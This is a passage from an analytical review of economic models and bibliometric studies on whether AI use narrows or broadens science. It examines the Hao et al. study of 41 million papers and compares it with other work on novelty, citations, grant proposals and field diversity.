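Gans also states that this middle range exists only when research costs are low enough, which doesn't seem to follow from his assumptions. If the AI's range is just below the step a scientist would normally take, she loses almost nothing by shortening her step slightly, and every decision in the gap becomes perfect. She should therefore shorten it regardless of her research costs, so the model may predict narrowing in more fields than Gans suggests.

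The sharp limit on the AI's range also matters. Gans expects a more gradual loss of accuracy to produce the same pattern with smoother transitions, which is plausible if accuracy still drops quickly around some distance. But if an AI halved the variance in every gap, however wide, the value of a step would become d − d²/12q and the best step would double to 6q. Scientists would then go further immediately, without narrowing first.

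The effect on economic growth is less settled. According to the June 2025 abstract of Gans's *Growth in AI Knowledge*, AI that can span wide gaps in knowledge encourages exploration and speeds up long-run growth, while AI with limited coverage may raise short-term efficiency but slows the advance of new ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* reports nearly the opposite result from the same paper, saying that modest AI raises growth when ideas are getting harder to find, while highly capable AI can slow growth because exploration leaves knowledge less dense. Gans may have revised the result between versions. Either outcome is possible in principle, since research far from existing knowledge opens up new areas but leaves later researchers with fewer known answers nearby.

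### Combining near and distant ideas

Competition between researchers plays little part in the gap-filling models, but the main result of *Bridging Distant Ideas* depends on it. In its model, researchers work for firms, and each firm chooses how far apart the ideas it combines should be. More distant combinations succeed less often but advance knowledge more when they do. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until another firm's innovation displaces it.

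AI performs a share α of the research tasks, which raises the success rate at every distance, and proportionally more for distant ideas. In the paper's simulations, the success rate at distance d is proportional to exp(−d / (1 + 2α)). Without AI, a combination at distance 2 succeeds 14% as often as one at distance close to 0. If AI does half the tasks, this rises to 37%. The advantage for distant ideas is an assumption, and it makes the model more likely to predict that AI widens exploration.

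Faster research also means that rivals innovate sooner, which shortens monopolies. By itself, this would reduce the reward for every innovation by the same proportion, so the shift toward nearby ideas requires a further assumption that distant discoveries open up more opportunities for rivals.

A monopoly that earns 1 a year is worth 1 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 10 if the firm discounts future profits at 5% a year and rivals displace it at a rate of 5% a year. If a more distant innovation attracted enough extra research to raise the displacement rate to 7.5%, a monopoly on it would be worth 8, or 20% less. If AI quadrupled both displacement rates, to 20% and 30%, the monopolies would be worth 4 and about 2.9, so the one on the more distant innovation would be worth 29% less.

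The firm chooses the distance at which the advantages and disadvantages of going slightly further cancel out:

h − s − (u / e) × H / (r + H) = 0

Here h is the proportional gain in the innovation's quality and s the proportional loss in the success rate. The last term, the loss from earlier displacement, depends on the rate of innovation H, the discount rate r, how strongly distance creates opportunities for rivals (u), and the extent to which research firms hinder each other (e). More automation lowers s, which favours distant ideas, but it also tends to raise H, which favours near ones. If u is zero, the last term disappears and firms never respond to more automation by choosing nearer ideas.

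In the baseline simulation, firms choose more distant combinations until AI does about 80% of research tasks, and nearer ones after that. Growth rises throughout because innovations arrive more often. In another simulation, distant discoveries bring larger gains but also more opportunities for rivals, and new firms can enter with less congestion. Distance peaks when AI does only about 25% of tasks, and growth peaks near 70%. The two peaks in distance are far apart, which is a good reason not to treat either percentage as a forecast.

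The model also gives a reason to worry about the retreat to nearby ideas. Firms take into account that a distant discovery would help rivals displace them, but they gain nothing from the later discoveries it makes possible. In the model, they choose ideas closer to existing knowledge than is best for society whenever each innovation raises the stock of knowledge by less than about 172%, which would be true of almost any single innovation. This comparison holds the number of firms and the level of automation fixed, so it doesn't show that society would be better off with less AI.

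One implication is that stronger patents could encourage more radical research. It is less clear how far any of this applies to universities. An academic can lose credit to a faster rival, but she doesn't lose a monopoly, and a discovery that opens up work for others may bring her more citations.

### Search over combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat science as a search through more possibilities than anyone could test. A thousand compounds form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. An AI model that predicts which combinations will work lets a laboratory test the few hundred most promising ones.

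One economic model divides research into generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them, and treats overall productivity as the product of the productivity of each stage. AI helps some stages more than others. AlphaFold helps greatly with design, while tools for generating questions have had subtler effects. The benefits also vary by field, since biology has plenty of data to learn from, whereas physics has few of the anomalies that might point to a new theory. According to Oettl's *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2026), AI reduced the time for circuit layout in chip design from months to hours, but coming up with ideas and testing the manufactured chips still hold back progress.

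Multiplying the stages' productivities together probably understates such bottlenecks. If design became ten times as productive, the product would rise tenfold, however slow testing was. But if the four stages must run one after another and each takes three months, instant design would only shorten a project from twelve months to nine.

Agrawal and colleagues mainly want to explain how much science gets done, but if AI helps some fields more than others, it would also affect the direction of science. Scientists who can change fields have a reason to move to those where AI helps most, which often already have the most data. This is one possible cause of the streetlight effect, in which researchers work where data are plentiful whether or not the important answers are there. Within a field, AI could instead widen the search. A chemist who can rank a million molecules with little effort may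 find a strange one worth testing, provided the predictions are still reliable for strange molecules.

*Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a finding that AI sped up drug discovery most for drugs of medium novelty, and for firms with enough expertise to filter out false positives. This suggests a limit on AI's predictions, which may remain useful somewhat beyond familiar compounds but not for the most unusual ones.

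### Which assumptions decide the direction

In these models, whether AI widens or narrows research depends mostly on where it lowers the cost of research. Carnehl and Schneider's researchers move further from existing knowledge if AI lowers costs everywhere, while Gans's scientists fill gaps if it lowers them only between known answers. The firms in *Bridging Distant Ideas* combine more distant ideas because AI boosts those combinations most, and they return to closer ones only when the threat from rivals outweighs that boost. These are assumptions about AI, and we can't determine from the models which is right. The right assumption may also change from one generation of AI to the next, or differ between a protein-structure model and a chat assistant.

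Agrawal and colleagues assume that some research tasks will still need human judgement for roughly the next ten years, although they accept that AI could eventually acquire it. That is a strong assumption given how quickly AI has improved. In Carnehl and Schneider's model, an AI agent that could choose research questions as well as answer them would be a researcher with very low costs. It would take steps close to 3q and rarely fail, but it would not attempt moonshots if its operators rewarded it only for the immediate value of each discovery. Operators who also benefited from later discoveries would have more reason to direct it toward distant questions, so the choice of reward could matter as much as the agent's ability.

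Agents might also make one of the model's stranger features more realistic. Carnehl and Schneider assume that all researchers choose in the same way and ignore earlier failures. When one fails because the true answer is far from the best estimate, every later researcher tries the same question in the same way and fails too. Human scientists are unlikely to get stuck so completely because they have different hunches, but many copies of one AI agent could if they couldn't see each other's failed attempts. Carnehl and Schneider's analysis suggests that they would move to a different question if they could see those attempts.

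In several other models, the effect of AI also changes direction as the AI improves, but for different reasons. In Acemoglu et al. (2026), sufficiently accurate AI advice can lead people to put so little effort into learning that general knowledge eventually disappears, whereas in Gans's model scientists keep making discoveries however good the AI becomes. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brain* (Mi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an "AI trap" at intermediate levels of knowledge, where faster AI progress slows innovation because AI summaries filter out information that would later have proved valuable. A dip or a peak in the data would therefore not be enough to show the cause.

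The narrowing of topics that Hao and colleagues measured also doesn't show which of these models is right. It could come from assistants that make gap-filling easier, from scientists adapting their work to a moderately capable AI, or from firms retreating under competition. They also measured collective breadth, while these models are mostly about individual novelty.

More specific observations could distinguish the models. If scientists choose questions to suit what the AI can do, new results should cluster at the edge of what it can reliably interpolate, and the cluster should move outward when a better version appears. Drug developers, for example, would then space their test doses further apart. If competition narrows research, the same AI tool should push firms toward nearby ideas more strongly in fields where rivals can quickly build on a distant discovery than in fields where long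 patents protect the innovator. If assistants narrow research by making gaps easier to fill, the narrowing should appear even in fields where nobody uses AI to apply the results. AlphaFold is an unusually good place to look for these patterns, because researchers know which proteins already had measured structures when it was released.

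## The study of 41 million papers

The 4.63% figure in the University of Chicago's announcement comes from a study by Hao, Xu, Li and Evans, published in *Nature* in January 2026. In *AI has supercharged scientists—but may have shrunk science*, Zhao (2026) calls it the largest analysis of its kind so far. The study found that scientists who use AI have more successful careers, but papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Both differences are real, but the evidence that AI caused science to narrow is much weaker.

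### Finding the papers that used AI

Hao and colleagues started with 41,298,433 English-language papers from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The papers were published from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science or geology. They excluded computer science and mathematics because researchers in those fields develop AI methods, and they wanted to study scientists who apply them.

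To find AI-augmented papers, the team trained a classifier to recognise titles and abstracts that read like those in AI journals. The classifier uses BERT, an early language model that is better at sorting text than writing it. The first positive examples were papers from eight AI journals and conferences, and the negative examples were a random 1% of the other papers. The team then used the partly trained classifier to find more venues that mostly publish AI research, and trained it again on papers from those venues.

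Twelve experts checked a sample of 1,320 papers, with three experts labelling each one. They nearly always agreed with each other, and the classifier scored 0.875 against their labels on a measure called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged papers that used AI, and R is the share of AI papers that the classifier flagged. If both were 87.5%, F1 would be 0.875. The classifier wrongly flagged, for example, a geology paper that used the words "representing" and "deep" in their ordinary senses.

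The classifier flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. The true number is less certain than the F1 score suggests. If only 1% of the papers it didn't flag had used AI, it would have missed about 410,000, more than it found. *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, used a classifier with almost the same score, 0.876, but flagged 1.57% of a larger set of 67.9 million papers. The earlier version found a similar gap in breadth, 4.96%, so that result doesn't seem to depend much on the share of papers flagged.

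Many of the methods that count as AI in the study are old. The most common include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and principal component analysis, which summarises many variables with a few. A commenter on the newsletter Programmable Mutter objected that the definition, which also includes logistic regression, is so broad that it could cover much of ordinary statistics. In that case, the study may have picked up long-term trends in quantitative research that have little to do with AI. The objection is weaker for papers from 2015 onward, when neural networks for analysing images and other complex data became common in the sample.

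### How much AI helps careers

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Physicists who used AI averaged 183 citations a year, compared with 51 for other physicists, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026). AI papers also received nearly twice as many citations a year as other papers.

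Junior scientists who used AI became project leaders sooner. The study treats the last author of a paper as its project leader, which is the usual convention in these fields. It follows 2,282,029 scientists who had not yet led a project and assumes that they become leaders at a constant rate λ. Counting only transitions that took more than a year, the average time is

t = 1/λ + 1

The rate was 0.158 a year for AI users and 0.130 for the others, which gives averages of 7.33 and 8.70 years. The study's abstract reports the difference, 1.37 years. Teams that used AI were also smaller, mainly because they averaged 1.99 junior members, compared with 2.89 in other teams. AI might therefore help the junior scientists who get a place on a team but reduce the number of places available to them.

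The large ratios for papers and citations partly reflect which scientists use AI. In the career analysis, one AI-augmented paper is enough to make someone an AI user, so scientists who publish a lot are more likely to qualify by chance. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 5 papers would have a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one with 50 papers would have a 31% chance, even if AI helped neither of them.

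Hao and colleagues tried to remove such differences by matching scientists with similar early careers. They compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in their third year with 1,926 who had similar citation counts up to that point but never used AI. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24.45% more citations a year. When the researchers matched scientists on early productivity instead, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers. Without matching, the differences were 384% for citations and 202% for papers, so matching removes most of the apparent advantage.

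Even the smaller figures may be too high. The comparison group included only scientists who never published an AI paper, and scientists who publish little are more likely to meet that condition. A modest career benefit would still give scientists a reason to choose problems that suit AI, but a much weaker one than the prospect of tripling their output.

### Knowledge extent and the 4.63% gap

To compare breadth, Hao and colleagues gave each paper a position in SPECTER2's 768-dimensional space. They then drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline and averaged their positions to find the centre, c. Knowledge extent is the distance from the centre to the farthest paper in the sample:

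KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

where pᵢ is the position of paper i. The study calls this a "diameter", though it is really closer to a radius. If four papers had positions 0, 0, 0 and 4 on a line, the centre would be at 1 and the knowledge extent would be 3.

The team did the same for 1,000 papers that didn't use AI, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines, and in more than 70% of the 200-plus sub-fields. The gap remained when the team used cosine distance, compressed the positions to 135 dimensions, or kept only papers that also appear in Web of Science. It is therefore unlikely to result from the choice of database or distance measure.

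The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The abstract describes a 4.63% drop in the "collective volume of scientific topics studied", but this figure is a difference in distance and can't be converted into a number of topics lost. On a flat map, a circle with a 4.63% shorter radius has 9% less area. In 768 dimensions, the same change in radius would shrink the volume to almost nothing, and AI papers clearly haven't abandoned almost every topic.

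A single outlier can also set the knowledge extent, so AI papers could have a smaller extent just because they include fewer outliers, even if typical AI papers were as varied as other typical papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used average distance instead of maximum distance and found that language models first expanded the space covered by medical research and later contracted it.

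The *Nature* study also measured entropy, and the results make it less likely that a few outliers explain the gap. Entropy is high when papers are spread evenly over a space and low when they bunch together in parts of it. A field whose papers are divided equally among four topics has an entropy of 2 bits, while one with 85% of its papers on one topic and 5% on each of the others has about 0.85 bits. AI papers had lower entropy in all six disciplines, so they seem to be more concentrated.

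### Papers that cite the same work

Hao and colleagues also studied what happened after a paper came out. They took all the papers that cited it and counted how often these follow-on papers cited each other. If n papers cite the original and there are k citations among them, then

engagement = 2k / (n(n − 1))

Ten follow-on papers form 45 pairs. If 9 of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 20%. If 7 are linked, it is about 16%, which is 22% lower. The study found a gap of this size between AI papers and others.

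The researchers see dense links among follow-on papers as a sign that a new field is forming. AI papers tend to form a star-shaped pattern instead, in which many papers cite a famous one but not each other. The researchers call these groups "lonely crowds". Fengli Xu, a co-author, told Zhao that scientists who see a star paper like AlphaFold's think about being the first to build on it.

Part of the 22% may come from group size, because the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of papers. If each follow-on paper cited two others in its group, engagement would be 44% in a group of 10 and 21% in a group of 20. AI papers get about twice as many citations as other papers, so they should score lower even if scientists' citation habits were identical. The description of the measure includes no adjustment for group size.

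Follow-on papers may also not cite each other because they cover different topics. A cancer researcher and a geologist might both cite a paper that introduces a good method for analysing images, but have no reason to cite each other. The study offers some support for this, since the papers citing an AI paper spread 3.46% farther from it than papers citing a non-AI paper spread from that paper. Hao and colleagues conclude that the narrower focus of AI research doesn't come from narrow follow-up work. The result also suggests that at least some AI papers are useful across a wider range of topics than they cover.

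Citations were also somewhat more concentrated among AI papers, though a small share of papers received most of the citations in both groups. About 22% of AI papers received 80% of the citations to AI papers. The Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if all papers had equal citations and 1 if a single paper had them all, was 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for the rest.

The evidence that lonely crowds duplicate each other's work is weaker. Hao and colleagues compared 590 million pairs of papers that cite the same earlier paper. Pairs that didn't cite each other were usually farther apart than pairs that did, but the closest of them were 76.51% closer. They take this to mean that some groups overlap without knowing it. But the pairs without a citation outnumbered the others by more than ten to one, so the closest among them would probably be closer by chance. The comparison also mixes pairs from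 AI and non-AI research, so it can't show that AI increases duplication.

### The data-availability explanation

Hao and colleagues think AI research clusters because AI needs data. According to Zhao, they suspect a feedback loop in which popular problems lead scientists to build large datasets, the datasets make AI attractive, and the resulting progress draws more scientists to the same problems. This is a version of the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look, in which each success makes the same area easier to search. Evans accepts that some scientists should work this way. But he told Brown (2026), in *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that he worries that if everybody does it, they will compete over ever smaller gains in performance.

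To test the explanation, Hao and colleagues sorted the papers into topics and counted how often titles and abstracts in each topic used words such as "data" and "dataset". Topics that used these words more often had a larger share of AI papers. The correlation was 0.24 in the machine-learning era (1980 to 2014), 0.36 in the deep-learning era (2015 to 2022) and 0.43 in the generative-AI era since then. The rise fits the idea that newer methods need more data. Still, a correlation of 0.43 accounts statistically for only about 18% of the variation in AI share between topics, and counting words is a crude way to measure how much data a topic has. AI papers probably mention datasets often, which would raise the count in topics where AI is popular.

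The team found little support for other explanations:

- AI was not noticeably more common in topics whose other papers had high citation counts or disruption scores.
- Its share of a topic was also almost unrelated to whether funders favoured AI papers there, according to 31 million funding acknowledgements.
- AI papers were cited more by papers without AI than by other AI papers, which the team takes as a sign that AI research doesn't form a closed set of topics.

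The correlations behind the first two findings were all below 0.1. The third finding is less convincing because papers without AI outnumber AI papers by about 130 to 1, so they would supply most of the citations even if AI researchers cited each other far more often than expected by chance.

A further check casts some doubt on the data explanation. The team divided topics into ten tiers by each factor and compared AI papers with other papers within each tier. The AI papers were still narrower in every tier. If this were only because AI drew scientists to data-rich topics, the gap should mostly disappear among topics with similar amounts of data. Some of the narrowing must therefore have another cause, such as the methods that AI papers share or a preference for particular datasets within a topic.

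Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist who studies science, told Zhao that the remedy is to build better datasets in fields that have made little use of AI. If data availability is the main cause, AI research should spread into those fields once the datasets exist.

### Did AI cause the narrowing?

The 4.63% figure comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, but readers often mistake it for a comparison of science before and after AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, for example, cites the study as showing that "the volume of studied topics has narrowed by 4.63%".

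Suppose biology had 100 laboratories that studied genomes and 900 that studied everything else. If all the genome laboratories adopted AI and nobody changed topic, a sample of AI papers would cover a much narrower range of topics than a sample of the others, but biology as a whole would be as broad as before. AI could have broadened biology if the genome laboratories used it to study more species than they otherwise would have.

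For science to narrow, AI would have to draw scientists away from topics they would otherwise have studied. That may be happening, but only seven or eight in every 1,000 papers in the dataset used AI, so the effect on overall breadth would have been slight. The share has grown quickly in recent years, and any effect could become much larger.

Any small group of papers that share a method may also cluster for that reason alone. Papers that use electron microscopes probably cover a narrower range of topics than papers that don't, but few people would conclude that the microscope narrowed science. A comparison with other methods would show whether AI papers are unusually narrow. Hao and colleagues compared AI with nanotechnology, but on citations rather than breadth.

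The most detailed criticism concerns how the study finds AI papers. Conor, a commenter on Programmable Mutter who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the classifier selects papers that share technical vocabulary, such as "neural network", and that shared vocabulary also brings papers closer together in the embedding space. SPECTER2 and the classifier both use titles and abstracts, so some of the 4.63% could be an artefact of wording. Removing the names of AI methods from the abstracts and measuring the distances again would show how much.

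Conor also argued that AI may suit a narrower set of research areas, and that the wider spread of papers citing AI work could be a sign that AI provides tools many scientists can use. He had a stake in the question, since Google DeepMind makes AlphaFold, but Evans also has a commercial affiliation with Google. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who writes the newsletter and has worked with Evans, replied that he read the study as a claim about how scientists currently use AI, and didn't think it implied that AI must weaken discovery. His reading is fair to Evans, who told Brown that AI "does not have to go there", but it doesn't address the problem of shared vocabulary.

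Differences in publication date may also explain some of the gap, but not all of it. Most AI papers are recent, while the other papers are spread over 45 years in which scientists' interests changed a lot. A sample that spans more years should cover a wider range of topics. But when Hao and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 4.8 million papers published from 2023 onward, AI papers were still narrower.

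The researchers say they can't fully establish causation, but public discussion has sometimes gone further. WYSO (2026) reports Evans as saying that this use of AI keeps scientists from starting new research on problems such as climate change and rare diseases, though it adds that the study can't show for certain that AI is the cause.

It is also unclear how much harm a 4.63% gap would do. Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) advises readers to treat the study's numbers as specific to their context and says the narrowing need not be bad. Hao and colleagues accept that a tighter focus could help scientists replicate results and reach practical solutions, but worry that science could get stuck on explanations that are only better than the nearest alternatives. Across 252 sub-fields, they found almost no relationship between breadth and either citations or disruption. They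 take this as a sign that breadth does no harm, but it equally suggests that narrower sub-fields were not doing visibly worse.

The results are least informative about chat assistants. Nearly 90% of the papers date from before 2023, and the classifier can only detect AI use that the title or abstract reveals. If a chemist asks a chatbot which molecule to study next and then runs an ordinary experiment, the classifier will normally count her paper as not using AI. If chatbots led thousands of chemists to the same molecules, the papers counted as not using AI would become narrower in scope too, and the gap between the two groups could shrink.

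## Other studies of papers and citations, and why they disagree

Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics than other papers. Other large studies have found that AI papers are more novel, that scientists who write with chatbots cite newer and less famous work, and that physics and mathematics have not narrowed. These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies measure different things and often cover different kinds of AI.

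### Papers that use AI as a method

Ding and colleagues compared 697,551 papers that used AI methods with 430,165 that didn't, all from 2004 to 2024. They measured each paper's recombinant novelty based on the journals it cited. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for novelty, after adjustments for year, field, number of authors and length of the reference list.

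The gain in new concepts was smaller. AI papers were 5.0 points more likely to introduce a phrase that nobody had used before and that at least one later paper used. This result depends on the statistical adjustments. In the raw data, AI papers were less likely to introduce such a phrase (20.6%, compared with 22.4% of other papers).

The results also varied with how a paper used AI:

| Use of AI | Top-tenth recombinant novelty (points above non-AI papers) | New phrase (points above non-AI papers) |
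|---|---|---|
| Applied an existing model as a tool | 19.1 | 2.3 |
| Adapted a model to a problem in its own field | 12.0 | 10.2 |
| Developed new AI methods | 10.3 | 7.3 |

Papers that only applied an existing model had the most unusual reference lists but the smallest gain in new concepts. Ding and colleagues accept that their high scores for unusual combinations may be largely mechanical. A biologist who uses an image-recognition model to count cells has to cite both AI and biology journals, so her paper will look novel even if her question about the cells is routine.

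A much larger study, *When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026), supports this explanation. It used a language model to identify the methods described in the abstracts of about 228 million scholarly works. Almost 75% of AI papers cited at least one computer-science paper, compared with under 30% of other papers. But AI papers were no more likely than others to cite work from any other field outside their own, except perhaps in a few areas of medicine. Their extra citations across disciplines are therefore mostly to computer science.

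Castro-Torres and colleagues also found that AI papers were concentrated in fewer topics. In most fields, the top five topics' share of AI papers was about 20 percentage points higher than their share of other papers. This agrees with Hao and colleagues' result but has a similar weakness. If a classification system has a topic such as "AI in medical imaging", AI papers will cluster there by definition.

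The study also misses a lot of AI use. In a sample of about 348,000 papers from *PLoS ONE*, AI methods were identifiable from the abstract in 2.1% of papers and from the full text in 7.6%. Authors are probably more likely to mention AI in the abstract when it is central to the paper. If papers that use AI only for a minor step cover more topics, the true concentration is lower than the study's estimate.

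Novelty scores don't account for retractions, which were also more common among AI papers in most health and social-science fields. In dentistry, for example, journals retracted 0.92 per 1,000 AI papers, compared with 0.44 per 1,000 papers that used other methods.

### How papers can become more unusual and more alike

Suppose four fields lie on a flat map, each 10 units from the middle: astronomy at (10, 0), ecology at (−10, 0), medicine at (0, 10) and archaeology at (0, −10). In each field, one scientist writes papers 1 unit from the field's centre, toward the middle of the map. A new image-analysis method then appears at (0, 0). All four scientists adopt it, and their papers move 3 units toward it.

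| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Astronomer's paper | (9, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Ecologist's paper | (−9, 0) | (−6, 0) |
| Doctor's paper | (0, 9) | (0, 6) |
| Archaeologist's paper | (0, −9) | (0, −6) |
| Distance of each paper from the centre of its field | 1 | 4 |
| Average distance between the four papers | 14.5 | 9.7 |

Four papers form six pairs. Two of these pairs are on opposite sides of the map and four are at right angles, so the average distances are

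before: (2 × 18 + 4 × 12.73) / 6 ≈ 14.5

after: (2 × 12 + 4 × 8.49) / 6 ≈ 9.7

Each paper is now four times as far from the centre of its field, but the four papers are also a third closer to each other. Ding and colleagues would record the first change as higher novelty and Hao and colleagues would record the second as narrowing, both correctly.

Even if AI papers are much closer together than other papers, science as a whole may barely narrow. Suppose each field has nine other scientists, who ignore the method and keep publishing at the field's centre. If we pick one of them from each field, their papers are 16.1 units apart on average, and the AI papers are 40% closer together than that. But the average distance between all 40 papers has fallen only from 12.3 to 12.1, or less than 2%. By some measures, science has even become broader, because the outer edge of the map hasn't moved and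 there are now more papers in a region between the fields.

*Oil & Water?* (Duede, Dolan and colleagues, 2024) used SPECTER2 embeddings to find the average position of AI papers and other papers in 20 fields from 1985 to 2022. As AI spread through a field's journals, the field's AI papers moved closer to AI papers in computer science and further from the rest of their own field. Some of this movement may only reflect shared technical vocabulary. The study also identified AI papers by keywords, so its sample includes papers that discuss AI without using it.

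If novelty comes mostly from importing a method, it should fade as the method becomes common. Once nine of the ten astronomers use the method, the centre of astronomy moves to (6.4, 0). An AI paper is then only 0.4 units from the centre, while the remaining astronomer's paper is 3.6 units away and looks more novel. Ding and colleagues' main estimate averages over two decades, so it doesn't show whether the advantage of AI papers has shrunk in this way.

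### What scientists cite when they write with AI

The example does not apply to chat assistants that help with writing, because a scientist who asks a chatbot to polish her introduction has no reason to cite AI research. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied scientists who use these assistants, drawing on 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. They looked for each scientist's first abstract that a language model had probably helped write, then compared the scientist's output before and after that date with that of similar scientists who showed no sign of using one.

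Users of language models went on to post more papers, with increases of 36.2% on arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (social science). These figures may be too high, because a scientist entering a productive period posts more abstracts, which gives the detector more chances to identify her as a user. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the apparent date of adoption may depend on productivity.

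The users also became 11.9% more likely to cite books, and their references were about four and a half months newer. The works they cited were, if anything, slightly less famous than before. This is evidence against the worry that language models mainly direct scientists to the classics.

Kusumegi and colleagues found a similar pattern in what people read. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chat feature based on GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. Visitors who reached arXiv through Bing then opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to visitors from Google, and opened papers that were about two months newer. Microsoft chose the release date, so this comparison is less likely than the others to reflect which scientists decided to use AI and when.

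Kusumegi and colleagues describe this as a more diverse knowledge base, but it doesn't show that scientists' topics became more diverse. A chemist could replace every old, famous reference with a new, obscure one from the same subfield. And if an assistant recommended the same obscure paper to a thousand chemists, their references would become more alike.

Yan and Ni measured breadth more directly, by checking which of 26 fields a paper's references came from. They calculated the entropy of the references' distribution across fields, which is 1.39 for an equal split between four fields. They compared articles by the same author in the same field, using a sample of about two million biomedical articles from 2021 to 2024.

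Going from no AI-like text to entirely AI-like text was associated with an increase in entropy of 1.277 in 2021 and 0.455 in 2024. For a more realistic increase of 10 percentage points, entropy would be about 0.13 higher in 2021 and 0.05 higher in 2024. So even in 2024, papers with more AI-like text drew on slightly more fields.

ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so the 2021 figure must mostly describe authors whose own writing happened to resemble a language model's. From 2023, the measure also picked up people who were using a language model. If those people cited an ordinary range of fields, the association would weaken even if nobody had changed what they cited. The falling figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that chatbots narrowed scientists' reading.

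Yan and Ni also found that AI-like text went with lower disruption scores in 2021 and higher ones from 2023. The change is small. When an author's share of AI-like text rose by 10 percentage points, the disruption score rose by about 0.015, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Kusumegi and colleagues' findings suggest a possible explanation, which is that an assistant that leads authors to less famous references could raise their disruption scores without making their research any more disruptive. In the earlier example, 7 later papers cited only the original paper and 3 cited it with its references, which gave a simplified disruption index of 0.40. Suppose those 3 had all cited the same famous review. If the original paper had cited a little-known paper instead of the review, perhaps only 1 of the 10 later papers would have cited that paper too, and the index would have been 0.80.

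### Grant proposals

Grant proposals are useful evidence because scientists write them before they do the research. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 5,700 confidential proposals to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) or the National Science Foundation (NSF), obtained from two large American universities and including proposals that failed. It also analyses about 131,000 public awards from the two agencies.

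They measured a proposal's distinctiveness by its average embedding distance from everything the agency had funded in the previous year, and ranked proposals within each year. When they compared proposals by the same investigator, those with high AI involvement (75th percentile) ranked about 5 percentile points lower in distinctiveness than those with low involvement (25th percentile) for NSF awards, and about 4 points lower for NIH awards.

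At the NIH, the same increase in AI involvement was associated with a funding chance about 4 percentage points higher. It was also associated with about 5% more papers from funded projects, but the study found no clear increase in highly cited papers. At the NSF, AI involvement was not clearly related to either funding or output.

Language models might make proposals sound alike without changing their content. To test for this, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, before chatbots were common, and measured the distances again. Average distinctiveness barely changed, which is good evidence that the lower scores reflect what scientists proposed as well as how they worded it.

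In the map example, papers moved away from their own fields toward a shared method. Here, proposals with more AI involvement are closer to the centre of what the agency already funds, so each one is less unusual. If many scientists moved toward that centre, the agency's portfolio would also narrow. But the study can't show that this has happened, because it only ranks proposals against others from the same year.

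The comparison also doesn't show why an investigator used AI more for one proposal than another. She might write her most ambitious proposal herself and leave a routine one to a chatbot. The routine proposal would then be less distinctive, but not because of AI.

AI-assisted proposals were less distinctive at both agencies, but they had an advantage at the NIH and no clear one at the NSF. This makes it less convincing that AI helps proposals at the NIH by making them more conventional. The two agencies may value different things, but Qian and colleagues didn't test any explanation for the difference.

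### Have whole fields narrowed?

If AI is narrowing science overall, the effect should eventually be visible without separating AI users from everyone else. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect in 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. It represented each paper by its scientific terms and measured a field's diversity by the average distance between random pairs of papers.

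Diversity was almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily from 2015, and the decline slowed slightly after 2021. In the health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of the similarity between papers came from standard statements about licensing, data and authors' contributions. Most of the decline disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. They think the rest comes from stock phrases they missed, which is plausible but hard to confirm.

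Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *More of the same?*. They searched about 26,000 papers in eight fields for passages that closely resembled recent work. They compared each paper with 3,000 papers from the previous five years, so the growth of the literature couldn't create extra matches. In 2015–2020, an average of 0.432% of a paper's text matched earlier work. By 2025 the figure was 1.343%, and a quarter of papers contained at least one matching passage.

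One paper cited the other in only about 5% of these matched pairs, so few of the matches came from openly building on an earlier paper. Doron-Arad and Mossel also used a language model to check whether matching passages expressed the same scientific idea. The model found 155 such pairs in the six years to 2020 and 459 in the next five years.

Both studies could be right, because near-duplicate papers barely change the average distance between papers in a field. Suppose a field has 1,000 papers, all at distance 1 from each other. If they were replaced by 500 pairs of identical papers, every paper would have a duplicate, but the average distance would fall only to 0.999. A field can therefore cover as many topics as before while neighbouring papers repeat each other more, so Bekkerman and colleagues' flat lines do little to rule out wasted effort.

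But the rise in repetition began in 2021, too early for chatbots to have started it. Doron-Arad and Mossel think language models may have accelerated the rise, but say their study doesn't establish the cause.

Narrowing is clearest in computer science, where it also began before ChatGPT. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025, using the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally their main keywords were distributed. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 after 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers rose from 40% to over 55%.

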